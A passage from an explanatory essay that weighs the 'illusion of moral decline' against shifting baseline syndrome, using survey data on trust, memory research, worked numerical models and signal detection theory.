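The games are also an imperfect record of everyday conduct. About 95% of the American samples were made up of college students, who could have become more cooperative while other people became less so, although people in the few non-student samples cooperated at about the same rate. Cooperation has also risen in China. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, again mostly of young adults, and found a larger increase over a shorter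 time.

### Bad news now, fading memories of bad news then

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by combining two tendencies that psychologists had already studied separately, and they call the combination biased exposure and memory, or BEAM. People seek out and attend to bad news about others more than good news, and the media give them plenty of it, which lowers their opinion of how people behave now. Their memories of bad events also fade faster than their memories of good ones. They may forget a bad event, misremember it as pleasant, or remember it without feeling upset. This raises their opinion of how people behaved in the past. When they compare the past with the present, they see a decline even if behavior has not changed.

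The two psychologists give a mathematical model of this in the supplement to their paper. A simpler version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose Ruth hears of ten acts by strangers every year, always four kind and six unkind. A fresh kind act adds one point to her opinion of people, and a fresh unkind act takes one away. After ten years, a kind act still adds 0.8 points, but an unkind act takes away only 0.5. Ruth also hears of ten acts a year by people she knows, and eight of those are kind.

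| | Strangers | People Ruth knows |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and unkind acts each year | 4 and 6 | 8 and 2 |
| Opinion of the present | 4 − 6 = −2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Opinion of ten years ago | 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 | 6.4 − 1 = 5.4 |
| Change Ruth sees | −2.2 | +0.6 |

Ruth concludes that strangers have become worse and her friends better, although neither group has changed. In general, if she hears of *K* kind acts and *U* unkind acts a year, the change she sees over ten years is 0.2*K* − 0.5*U*. She sees a decline whenever there are more than two unkind acts for every five kind ones. Even with five of each, she would see a decline of 1.5 points. Bad news could also produce the illusion without any bias in memory. If kind and unkind acts both kept half their force, Ruth would rate strangers at −1 ten years ago and −2 now. In this version, either bad news or biased memory can therefore create the illusion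 of decline, and together they create a larger one.

Whether Ruth sees improvement among her friends depends on how she forms her opinion. Suppose she judges by the proportion of kind acts in what she remembers, rather than by adding up points. After some memories have faded, kind acts make up 52% of what she remembers of strangers from ten years ago, compared with 40% today. For her friends, the figures are 86% and 80%. She would then see decline in both groups, though less among her friends.

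In the version with points, if the fading continues at the same rates, Ruth rates the strangers of 20 years ago at about 1.1. The more distant decade therefore adds only 0.9 points to the decline she sees, compared with 2.2 for the recent one. Similarly, the 698 Americans saw a fall of 0.37 between 2010 and 2020 but only 0.15 between 2000 and 2010. However, if most of the fading happens early, older people should see less decline per year of life than younger people, and in the group of 347 they did not. Slower fading would reduce this mismatch, but people cannot rate the year they were born from memory in any case.

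### Whose bad memories fade?

Psychologists have good evidence that people remember their own experiences as better than they felt at the time, a tendency now usually called rosy retrospection. In 1997 Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues described it as the "rosy view" after questioning people before, during and after holidays, including a three-week bicycle tour of California. People remembered the trips more fondly than they had rated them while away.

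Other researchers have measured how emotions fade by asking people to write down events as they happen, rate how pleasant or unpleasant each one feels, and rate the same events again weeks or months later. Unpleasant feelings usually weaken more than pleasant ones, a pattern known as the fading affect bias. As an example, Mastroianni told the Harvard Gazette that having an invitation to a school prom turned down hurts at the time but may seem funny years later, while a good prom remains a good memory.

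The prom is an event in a person's own life, but BEAM depends on the same thing happening with the misdeeds of strangers. The evidence for this is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. In 1991, John Skowronski and three colleagues had students keep one diary about their own lives and another that included events from someone else's. At the end of the semester, the students rated how strongly they remembered each event. They remembered pleasant events more strongly than unpleasant ones from their own lives, but unpleasant events more strongly from the other person's life.

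People might remember strangers' bad acts clearly and still feel less upset by them over time. But memories of politics and the news, from which people learn much of what they know about strangers, seem hard for the theory to explain. PsyPost's *The fading affect bias impacts most memories* describes a study of election memories in which unpleasant feelings, relative to pleasant ones, faded less for political events than for other events. The more conservative participants were, the less their unpleasant political feelings faded. From BEAM alone, one might therefore expect conservatives to see less decline than liberals, but they see more. A single election is weak evidence, since feelings about it may depend on who won.

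*Pausing to reflect during news consumption counteracts negativity biases in memory* (Sinclair, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) treats memory for news as biased towards the negative. If people remember bad news better than good, the past should look worse to them and they should perceive less decline. The steady supply of bad news, the first half of the mechanism, is therefore a better-supported explanation of what people think about strangers than the second half, which concerns memory. Ruth's case shows that bad news could be enough by itself to create an impression of decline, provided that old impressions fade at all.

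### People one knows

Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for situations in which BEAM predicts a weaker illusion or none. One was when people judged the years before they were born, which they can't remember, and they saw no decline in those years. Another was when people judged those they deal with in daily life, about whom most people presumably hear more good than bad.

For this second test, the researchers asked 283 Americans about people in general and about the people in their "personal worlds", such as friends, relatives and colleagues. The participants compared 2005 with 2020 on the same seven-point scale.

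| Change that participants saw | People in general | People in their own lives |
|---|---|---|
| In the same individuals over 15 years | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Between the older people of 2005 and the younger people of 2020 | −0.44 | −0.23 |

Participants thought that individuals in general had become a little worse, but that the individuals they knew had become better. They also rated the younger people who had come into their lives below the older people who had left, but by a smaller margin than for people in general. As predicted, when participants judged people they knew, the perceived decline reversed in the first comparison and shrank in the second.

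The researchers recruited 500 people online but excluded more than two fifths of them, mostly for failing attention checks. With everyone included, neither the overall decline nor the worsening of individuals in general was statistically significant, though the improvement among people the participants knew remained. The exclusions were reasonable because careless answers can easily hide a small effect, but a repeat with a better sample would help.

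The improvement also has simpler explanations. The youngest participants were in their early twenties, so many of the people they had known since 2005 were children then. Children become more considerate as they grow up, so a participant who reported this may have been right. People also lose touch with friends who treat them badly and stay close to those who treat them well, and over 15 years friends have many chances to be kind. No independent record exists of how the participants' friends behaved, so the researchers could not tell whether the improvement was an illusion.

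Mastroianni and Gilbert write that there are surely many reasons why people might judge those they know differently from others, and that BEAM is "at best, just one". They conclude that their two tests make BEAM a viable candidate but do not show that it caused the illusion. To test this directly, researchers would have to change how much bad news people receive, or measure what they remember of it, and then see whether their belief in decline changes too.

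### Other explanations, and what people think has improved

Protzko and Schooler (2022), in *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, trace complaints about the young to a different fault of memory. Adults cannot accurately recall what children used to be like, so they base their picture of those children on what they themselves are like now. For example, a keen reader imagines that the children of her day loved books, so today's children seem less interested in reading by comparison.

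The two psychologists tested this idea on 1,264 American adults, looking at virtues and at one fault, entitlement. As the theory predicts, people who felt less entitled were more likely to think that children had become more entitled. But the association was tiny, about 0.06 where 1 would be perfect, and a similar test with self-sufficiency found no clear association. Mastroianni accepts that such projection may explain why people think worse generations are replacing better ones, but it does not explain why they also think that the same individuals have become worse.

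Mastroianni also considers other causes. Adults are usually kinder to children than to one another, so people might mistake their own growing up for a change in society. But participants also saw a decline after the age of 20, when that change should have been largely over. People might also simply repeat stories about a golden age, although that would not easily explain why they see a decline in the last ten years. Mastroianni thinks each of these could contribute, and nothing in the evidence requires a single cause.

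People do see improvement in some areas. In the American surveys, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51% said this about people with physical disabilities, and 50% said it about gay people. Mastroianni and Gilbert take these answers as a sign that people were reporting considered beliefs rather than a vague despair about humanity.

Bad news and fading memories alone don't easily explain these exceptions. News about racism is often bad, and people whose memories of past racism had faded might easily conclude that it had got worse. People probably draw on other knowledge when they answer. They know that American states once enforced racial segregation by law and that gay couples once could not marry, and they can compare those facts with the present. Few people have such definite knowledge when a pollster asks whether strangers were more honest ten years ago, yet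 Mastroianni notes that almost nobody in the surveys said they didn't know.

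## Why the same survey answers fit both explanations

Older people tend to report more decline than younger people do, whether researchers ask about fish or about morality. Researchers on shifting baselines conclude that the young do not know what has been lost. Mastroianni and Gilbert found the same age difference and concluded that everyone has the same illusion of decline, which adds up over a longer life. The answers alone do not show which explanation is right. Similarly, when people's ratings of current conditions stay the same for decades, either conditions have not changed or people's standards have fallen along with them.

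### Why older people report more decline

Among the 347 Americans who compared people's conduct in 2020 with conduct in the year they were born, the perceived decline grew by about 0.02 points with each year of age, so a 65-year-old typically reported about 0.8 points more decline than a 25-year-old. But young and old perceived the same decline per year of life, about 0.02 points, so Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the difference to the longer period older people were judging.

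In environmental studies, Soga and Gaston treated reports of more deterioration as a sign of a higher baseline. By the same rule, the morality survey would count as support for shifting baseline syndrome.

Suppose a 25-year-old reports a fall of 0.5 points since birth and a 65-year-old reports a fall of 1.3. Both answers work out to an average fall of 0.02 points a year, and how accurate they are depends on the actual change.

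| How conduct really changed | The 25-year-old | The 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Imagines a fall of 0.5 | Imagines a fall of 1.3 |
| Fell by 0.02 points a year | Is right | Is right |
| Fell by 0.04 points a year | Misses half of a fall of 1.0 | Misses half of a fall of 2.6 |

All three histories fit the same answers, so the fact that older and younger people report the same yearly rate of decline doesn't show that the decline is imaginary. It does count against the idea that people judge things more pessimistically as they age, because older people should then have reported a faster decline.

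Young and old people may not see the same yearly rate of decline. The margin of error in the survey of 347 people is wide enough that 65-year-olds could see a decline 0.02 points a year faster than 25-year-olds do, a difference about as large as the average rate. But Mastroianni and Gilbert surveyed another 387 people in 2021 and found almost no difference between young and old in the yearly rate, with a margin of error of about 0.01 points for the same 40-year age gap.

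Those 387 people also rated conduct before their own birth. Their average ratings were 5.05 for 40 years before birth, 5.14 for 20 years before birth, 5.13 for the year of birth and 4.27 for 2021. BEAM predicts this pattern, but generational amnesia would produce it too if morality had been declining all along. Each generation would take the world it was born into as normal and know nothing of earlier losses, like the cod fishers who all used their own youth as the baseline.

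Asking everyone about the same dates is fairer. Among the 698 people who rated 2000, 2010 and 2020, age made no significant difference to how much decline they saw. But among the 283 who compared 2005 with 2020, older participants saw more decline, by about 0.02 points for each year of age, or 0.6 points between the ages of 30 and 60. A longer life cannot explain that difference, since everyone was judging the same 15 years. The older participants may have remembered 2005 better or exaggerated more. The researchers had also excluded more than two fifths of the participants from this survey, so the result may not hold up.

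Researchers on shifting baselines have the same difficulty when they lack records. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that memory illusions could have affected their result, but doubt that the effect was large, because nearly all the sites were deteriorating. That makes the first row of the table unlikely for most sites. But the deterioration doesn't show how much of the gap between young and old comes from ignorance among the young and how much from exaggeration among the old. It also doesn't confirm every change that people report, since a valley can lose its forest while its rainfall stays the same.

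Jones and colleagues used volunteers' bird counts to show that older people ranked the British birds of the past more accurately than younger people. Without those counts, the same age difference would have been equally good evidence that older people misremembered the past.

### From flat ratings to no decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert had no such counts of everyday kindness, so they used level ratings. They collected 107 questions about present conduct that pollsters had put to representative samples of Americans at least twice, ten or more years apart. Nearly 4.5 million people answered between 1965 and 2020. The questions included whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves, and how often the respondent had carried a stranger's belongings in the past year.

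On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. In 33 sets of surveys from outside the United States, with 7.4 million respondents, it explained less than 0.2%. For example, Mastroianni writes in Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023) that about 90% of people report every year that others treated them with respect the day before.

The argument from these ratings to an illusion has four premises:

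1. People's average answers hardly changed.
2. People in different years judged by the same standard.
3. Their answers reflect how people actually behave.
4. The questions cover the kinds of conduct, and the years, in which people see decline.

If all four are true, conduct hardly changed and the people who reported a decline were wrong.

Shifting baselines cast doubt on the assumption that people judge by the same standard over time. People might get used to worse conduct, as passengers get used to late buses, and give it the same rating as before. The ratings would then stay flat during a real decline.

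Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions named particular acts, such as letting a stranger go first in a queue. That largely answers this worry for those questions, but the answers may still not reflect how people behave. People may overstate their own kindness, and the number of kind acts also depends on opportunity, since someone who shops online stands in fewer queues.

Other questions leave more to the respondent's judgement. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 2002 to rate the country's moral values. In Experimental History, Mastroianni uses a Gallup series as an example of ratings that show no overall trend, and notes that about 70% of people in the same survey say each year that morality is getting worse. Each year from 2002 to 2013, between 32% and 45% of people rated moral values as "poor" (Gallup, 2026).

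The ratings have since become much less steady. The share answering "poor" reached 54% in 2023, when Gallup put the average since 2002 at 43%. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Poll shows Americans’ confidence in US moral values continuing to decline* reports that it hit a record 56% in May 2026, 12 points higher than a year earlier. Politics seems to explain much of the movement. Gallup reports that 73% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats rated moral values as poor in 2024, but that Democrats were the more negative party by 11 points after Donald Trump returned to office. Everyday conduct can hardly have changed that fast. So these ratings are weak evidence of whether morality has declined, both when they were steady and now that they have fallen.

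Scott Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that the surveys also cover too little time. By his count of the American questions, only one series begins in the 1960s and three more in the 1970s, while most cover roughly 2000 to 2015. He argues that people who talk about the good old days rarely mean the year 2000. Even if he is right, Mastroianni and Gilbert's own participants perceived a fall of half a point between 2000 and 2020. The flat ratings count against that belief, though they have little bearing on a comparison with 1950.

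The oldest series tracks whether people would be afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. About 34% said yes in the 1960s and about 37% in recent years, yet Alexander cites figures showing that violent crime became about two and a half times as common. He suggests that many people moved to the suburbs as crime rose and felt as safe there as they once had in the city. Crime figures are imperfect because they depend on how many victims go to the police. Still, this level rating stayed almost flat while an independent record changed a great deal.

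### How a large fall can explain less than 1%

The most serious objection concerns trust. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful" with others. In Alexander's reading of the graph, the share who trust most people fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly 50 years. Yet Mastroianni and Gilbert classed the change as negligible, and Mastroianni told Nautilus that the answers to such questions "don't really change over time".

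Alexander noticed that the survey year explained only 0.8% of the variation in the answers on trust. He suspected, but was not sure, that this statistic makes a big change sound small, and a short calculation shows that he was right.

Each trusting answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the answers differ. If trust falls evenly from 45% to 30% and each year's survey is the same size, the mean of all the answers is 0.375 and their variance is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234.

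The yearly averages differ from one another much less. They are spread evenly over a range of 0.15, and the variance of an even spread is the square of its range divided by 12:

0.15² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0019

The share of variance that the year explains is therefore:

0.0019 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

So a 15-point fall gives exactly the figure Alexander found. The percentage is tiny because people in any single year disagree so much. Knowing the year barely helps to predict one person's answer, since the best guess in both the first and last surveys is "you can't be too careful". Even if trust had fallen evenly from 100% to zero, the year would explain only a third of the variance.

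The same arithmetic applies to the other questions. When people split fairly evenly on a yes-or-no question, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a change of about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how the surveys are spaced. Readers can't tell from this statistic whether that change is small or important.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian test that treated a change as negligible if it was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation here is about 48 points, so the limit was about 4.8 points, and the whole 15-point fall is about three times that. Alexander reports that the trust question still counted as negligible, so the limit must have applied to the change over some shorter period. If that period was a single year, trust could have fallen by nearly 5 points a year, and reached zero within a decade, and still have counted as negligible.

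Mastroianni makes a better argument for stability in Experimental History, writing that some of the measures rose a little, some fell a little, and on average they did not change. A general moral decline should have lowered most of them. To judge this argument, we would want to know how many points each measure moved and in which direction, but a share of variance doesn't show either.

Other researchers still rely on the original result. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) calls the illusion "well-established" and describes ratings of present morality as relatively stable. It uses the illusion to test whether people change their view of the past after talking to an AI model grounded in texts from before 1930. If some of the decline people believe in is real, an experiment designed to correct them could leave them with a new false belief.

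### What has happened to trust

*Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A Pew Research Center poll in 2023–24 also found 34%. By the calculation above, a steady 12-point fall would explain only about 0.5% of the variance.

Average trust has dropped mainly because less trusting generations have replaced more trusting ones. When Pew asked more than 4,000 people the same question in 2020 and again in 2025, 14% had become more trusting and 11% less. A country can therefore lose much of its trust while few people notice themselves becoming less trusting. Most of the loss of cod in the bay was similarly spread across several lifetimes.

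How low trust appears now depends on how the question is worded. In February 2025, 55% of Americans said most people can be trusted when the other option was that most people can't be, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. The figure was 52% in 2018. A third version of the question also showed no change over those years. Pew's comparisons for these two wordings begin in 2018, so they can't be used to check the earlier fall.

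The way people take the survey may also matter. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, conducted it mostly in person until 2018, mainly online in 2021, and both ways in 2022 and 2024. Pew Research Center leaves the 2021 survey out of the trend because it was mainly online. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an online data essay by Well-Being in America, puts trust at 24.8% in 2024. Pew's surveys suggest that trust has been roughly flat since 2018, so some of the latest drop may come from the new method.

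The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked Americans whether most people can be trusted and whether Americans' trust in one another had been growing or shrinking. The share who said most people can be trusted was 55% in 2021 and 54% in 2026, and never went below 51% in between. Yet in June 2026, 82% said trust had been shrinking and only 5% said it had been growing.

The question doesn't say which date to compare with. The 82% who answered "shrinking" scored a hit if the comparison is with the 1970s, but their answer is close to a false alarm if it is with 2021. Older people have seen more of the long fall, but the share who said "shrinking" was much the same in every age group, between 77% and 85%. It was 82% even among people born in the 2000s, although the trusting share of that group had risen from 23% to 35% in five years. They may have learned about the long fall from others, or they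 may expect things to be getting worse.

These surveys measure trust directly, so people who report a long fall in trust can be right about it. But a fall in trust doesn't necessarily mean a fall in honesty. People might trust strangers less because they hear more bad news about them, and cooperation among strangers in laboratory games did not fall over the same decades. Silver and colleagues also cite surveys in which trust rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide moral decline.

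### Standards learned in youth

Alexander also proposes that people could see moral decline even if their memories are accurate, because they may keep judging society by the standards they learned when young. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, working hard and waiting until marriage to have sex. By Alexander's figures, church membership fell from 75% to 50% between 1940 and 2020, while the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from 20% to 75%. Both changes are declines by the standards of 1940. Alexander found that the American questions on present conduct did not cover sex, religion, drugs or hard work.

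This explanation is nearly the reverse of a standard that falls with conditions, but it can also produce flat ratings. Suppose everyone's rating of society starts at 5 out of 7 at birth and drops by 0.02 points a year as society moves away from the values of their childhood. A 20-year-old would then give a rating of 4.6 and a 70-year-old 3.6. As long as the population kept the same mix of ages, the average would be the same in every survey, because young people with new standards would keep replacing old people. Everyone would still be correct to report that society had become worse by their own standards.

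Alexander sees some support for this in the fact that people rated the time 40 years before their birth slightly lower than the time 20 years before it. Fading memories would not explain that difference, but people who judge by the standards of their own childhood might well look down on earlier times too. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's main analysis, the difference was small enough to be chance, but it became statistically significant when they added back the participants they had excluded.

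The explanation works better for questions about "moral values" than for ratings of how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people are, since hardly any generation has learned to admire dishonesty. It also implies that older people should think worse of their contemporaries than younger people do, but the opposite is true of trust. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 60% of people born before 1960 thought most people would try to be fair to them, compared with 28% of those born in the 2000s. Trust is only one part of how people judge each other, so this does not refute Alexander. Mastroianni and Gilbert have made the data from their studies public, so anyone could check whether their older participants rated the people of 2020 lower than the younger ones did.

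## How one person can make both errors

One person can miss a real decline and imagine another by being wrong about different years. In Eastmere, the number of nesting lapwings fell from 60 pairs to 15 between 1980 and 2000 and has not changed since. Suppose that Sam, who was born in 2000, believes the number was steady before his birth and has been falling ever since. He misses the loss of 45 pairs before he was born and sees a decline during his lifetime that did not happen.

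People can make both errors in other ways. They might notice that something is getting worse without realising by how much. They might redefine a problem as it becomes rarer or more common. Or they might be poor at telling decline from stability and inclined to answer "decline" when unsure.

### Decline since birth and none before

Many Americans hold a belief about morality that resembles Sam's belief about lapwings. The 387 people whom Mastroianni and Gilbert surveyed in 2021 thought morality had declined since they were born, but not before. They rated the year they turned 20 at 4.96 out of 7, about 0.2 points lower than the year of their birth and about 0.7 points higher than the time of the survey. The ratings for the year of birth and for 20 years earlier passed a statistical test of equality, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. The ratings for 20 and 40 years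 before birth did not pass, so participants may have seen a slight improvement between those dates.

Generational amnesia also makes people miss declines that happened before they were born. If morality had really fallen until these participants were born and then stopped, they would have missed that decline and imagined a later one.

The finding that people see decline within their own lives is robust. Anderson (2025), in *Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, repeated an earlier survey from the same project with 86 people. They saw a fall of 1.08 points since birth, compared with 0.92 in the original. The fall between birth and age 20 was 0.28 points, close to the original 0.31, but in this small sample the margin of error included no change. Anderson did not ask about the years before birth, so the replication does not test when the perceived decline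 begins.

Britons' views of life in general also depend on how far back they look, but in a different way. According to YouGov's *Nostalgia for past decades has increased significantly in the last five years*, 57% say life was better in the 1990s than now, and 60% say so of the 2000s. They are closely split on the 1960s and 1970s, while 53% think life was worse in the 1950s, and they rate earlier periods even lower. Most people alive today cannot remember the 1950s, but they have probably heard about cold houses and rationing. So people do not always assume that nothing changed before their time, though someone who knows the broad history of living standards may still know nothing about past lapwing numbers.

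Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that people judge society by the moral standards of their birth years, which would also put the start of the decline near birth. He adds that a later generation could live up to an old standard better than the people who first held it, for example if adultery became rarer. People would still see decline if society's standards moved away from the old ones faster than behaviour improved by the old standards.

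By the same reasoning, people should also mark down the years before their birth. The participants took off about 0.2 points for the 20 years after their birth and nothing for the 20 years before. This is weak evidence against Alexander's explanation, because people may know little about how standards differed before their time, and they learn many of their own standards from parents who grew up a generation earlier.

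Childhood may matter more than the year of birth. YouGov asked 2,000 American adults which decade was best on 20 measures, and no decade stood out consistently. Marketingscience.info's *When America was ‘great,’ according to data* reports that age mattered more than anything else, and that people tended to place the most moral society in the years when they were 8 to 11. Mastroianni and Gilbert could not have found this peak, because they asked about the years when people were born and turned 20, but none in between. The peak fits Alexander's account, since children of that age are learning right from wrong. But adults also shelter children from bad news, which could make those years look better by any standard.

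In Alexander's account, as in Pauly's, people take the world of their youth as normal, notice departures from it and know little of what came before. Pauly's fishers are right that the fish have gone, but someone who treats every departure from childhood standards as a decline will sometimes object to a change that others consider neutral or good.

The main weakness of this way of reconciling the errors is that it covers only generational amnesia. Tom missed the loss of Eastmere's lapwings even though it happened during his lifetime, when people are supposed to see decline. It is also unclear whether Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants made both errors. They believed that morality was steady before they were born, but they missed a real decline only if morality was falling then, and the two psychologists think it was not. To show that someone made both errors, researchers would need a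 record of the periods before and after that person's birth, like the warden's notebook.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

People can also be right that things are getting worse while badly underestimating the total loss. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how. Conditions start at 100 and fall by *d* points each year. A person's standard for what is normal also starts at 100, and each year it moves a fraction *a* of the way towards present conditions. The felt shortfall is the gap between the standard and the conditions. Each year the person gets used to part of the gap, and the latest fall adds to it:

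next year's shortfall = (1 − *a*) × this year's shortfall + *d*

The shortfall stops growing when the person's standard falls as fast as conditions do, which happens when the shortfall reaches *d* ÷ *a*. If conditions fall by 1 point a year (*d* = 1) and the standard moves a fifth of the way toward them each year (*a* = 0.2), the shortfall settles at 5 points.

| Years of decline | Total fall | Felt shortfall | Share of the fall that the person feels |
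|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 12% |

After 40 years, conditions have fallen to 60, and the person would be content with 65. She has felt some decline throughout, but never more than 5 points. If she rates conditions by how far they fall short of her standard, she will give almost the same rating in year 40 as in year 20, and will say in both years that things have got worse.

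The model also produces a false alarm after the decline ends. If conditions stop falling in year 40, the shortfall shrinks by a fifth each year, so after five years conditions still seem to the person about 1.6 points below normal. She might easily say that things have got worse in the past five years, although they haven't changed.

This false alarm fades, however, so the model does not explain a lasting belief in a decline that never happened. If conditions stay level for long enough, the shortfall disappears, and if they improve, the person feels an improvement. One further assumption changes this. Suppose that fading memories of bad events pull the standard towards a level *r* points better than present conditions. The shortfall then settles at *r* + *d* ÷ *a*. With *r* = 2 and the same speed of adjustment as before, the person feels the following:

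| What is happening | Felt shortfall once it settles |
|---|---|
| Conditions fall by 1 point a year | 7 |
| Conditions do not change | 2 |
| Conditions improve by 0.2 points a year | 1 |

The same person now feels only 7 points of a 40-point fall and also feels a decline when conditions are level or slowly improving. She would stop feeling a decline only if conditions improved by at least 0.4 points a year. In this version, one rule for adjusting the standard produces both shifting baselines and declinism.

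However, the model fits Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys badly. If a standard moves a fifth of the gap each year, a 65-year-old should feel hardly any more decline than a 25-year-old. In the surveys, older people perceived more decline since birth than younger people did, at about the same yearly rate. The standard would have to move by perhaps half a per cent of the gap each year to produce that result. A standard that slow would hide very little within a lifetime, and the person would feel about 36 points of the 40-point fall.

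People also overestimate some changes. Mastroianni writes in Experimental History that he once asked people how public opinion had shifted on a range of issues. They usually thought it had shifted more than it had, or got the direction wrong. The model may therefore describe how people react to their surroundings better than it describes how they answer questions about particular dates. Someone content with today's traffic can still work out, when a pollster asks, that the roads must have been emptier in 1980.

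### Categories that stretch and shrink

The model assumes that people's standards change while the meaning of what they are judging stays the same. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that the meaning can change too (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). They showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. For one group, that proportion then fell in steps, reaching 6% by the 351st dot and staying there. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

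The change happened even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants, or made the proportion of blue dots drop suddenly. When blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some of the borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues then tested judgements closer to social life. As threatening faces became rarer, students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

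This could happen because people compare each example with other recent ones. A dot in the exact middle of the color range is bluer than half of the other dots when half are blue, but bluer than 94% of them when only 6% are blue. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later experiment by Levari that supports this explanation. The effect shrank or disappeared when Levari added more extreme examples of the rare category so that the borderline ones kept their relative position.

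The same adjustment can hide an improvement or a decline. Suppose a bus driver carries 100 passengers a day. Every day, twenty are curt, but the number who insult her changes.

| | Insults | Curt remarks she counts as rude | Rude passengers she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manners improve: before | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Manners improve: after | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Manners worsen: before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Manners worsen: after | 20 | 0 | 20 |

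The driver still reports 20 rude passengers a day, whether insults have become four times rarer or four times more common. Asking her how many passengers insulted her would reveal the change.

Levari and colleagues suggest that expanding categories may be one source of the widespread belief that the world is getting worse. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that people may fail to notice that a problem has become less common. For the driver to think that manners had worsened while insults fell from 20 to 5, she would have to count more than 15 of the curt passengers as rude. A category can expand that far, but the experiments don't show that it usually does. The researchers also didn't ask the students whether blue dots had become rarer. Some students knew that blue dots would become rarer and widened the category anyway, so a person may understand a trend and still judge each new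 case more harshly.

The size of the effect also varies. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened only slightly as clear symptoms became rarer. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which the category of overweight bodies shifted for women but apparently not for men, which suggests that social expectations matter as well as how common the examples are.

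A more serious limitation is that the category can also narrow when examples become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). Each person did the task once without feedback and once with the computer marking every answer right or wrong. When blue dots fell from half of the total to a tenth, people called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as in the original experiment, but fewer with feedback.

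Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can monitor. Without feedback, people may notice that they keep answering "no" and say "yes" more often to compensate. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. The effect of feedback can also last. With rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, the category widened only for people who had not already done the task with feedback.

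People rarely get such feedback about manners or morals in daily life, so Levari's original result may apply better there. But a widening category mainly helps explain why people miss improvement, and a narrowing one why they miss decline. Neither is enough to explain why people see decline where there is none.

### Telling declines apart and leaning towards an answer

Researchers who study such tasks use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one of the answers (the criterion, or response bias). For judgements of decline, sensitivity is how well a person's answers separate real declines from other cases. Response bias, here called lean, is how readily the person answers "decline" whatever the facts.

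Both are calculated from two percentages. The hit rate is the share of real declines that a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without a real decline in which the person reports one anyway. A function called *z* converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5 and 84% about 1. Percentages below 50% become negative, so 16% becomes about −1.

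sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

lean towards "decline" = [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Psychologists usually reverse the sign of the second number, so that a positive criterion means a reluctance to say "yes". Suppose four people each judge 100 real declines and 100 cases without a decline:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Lean towards "decline" |
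|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Bill | 84% | 69% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Carol | 31% | 16% | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Dev | 100% | 100% | None | As strong as possible |

Dev answers "decline" every time. He never misses a real decline, but his answers contain no information, because he would give the same answer whatever had happened. Bill makes both errors. He misses 16 real declines and reports 69 that did not happen, because he is poor at telling the cases apart and also tends to answer "decline". Carol is no better than Bill at telling them apart, but she tends to answer "no decline".

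A researcher would find Ann and Bill equally good after testing them only on real declines, and Ann and Carol equally good after testing them only on cases without a decline. Most studies of shifting baselines and of declinism have used only one kind of case, so they cannot separate sensitivity from lean.

Bill's answers are somewhat informative, especially when he says there has been no decline. He usually reports decline, and when he does he is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. His occasional reports of no decline are right 66% of the time. The pattern is reversed for Carol, who rarely reports decline but is right 66% of the time when she does.

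Personal amnesia lowers sensitivity. If Tom remembers the past as much like the present, a large loss and no loss will look alike to him. Generational amnesia can remove it altogether. Ella has no information about the lapwings of 1980, so she has to guess, and her answer depends on her lean. The people who estimated how cooperation in laboratory games had changed were in the same position, and on average they guessed that it had fallen. So the poor knowledge of the past that shifting baseline syndrome describes gives declinism more influence over what people say.

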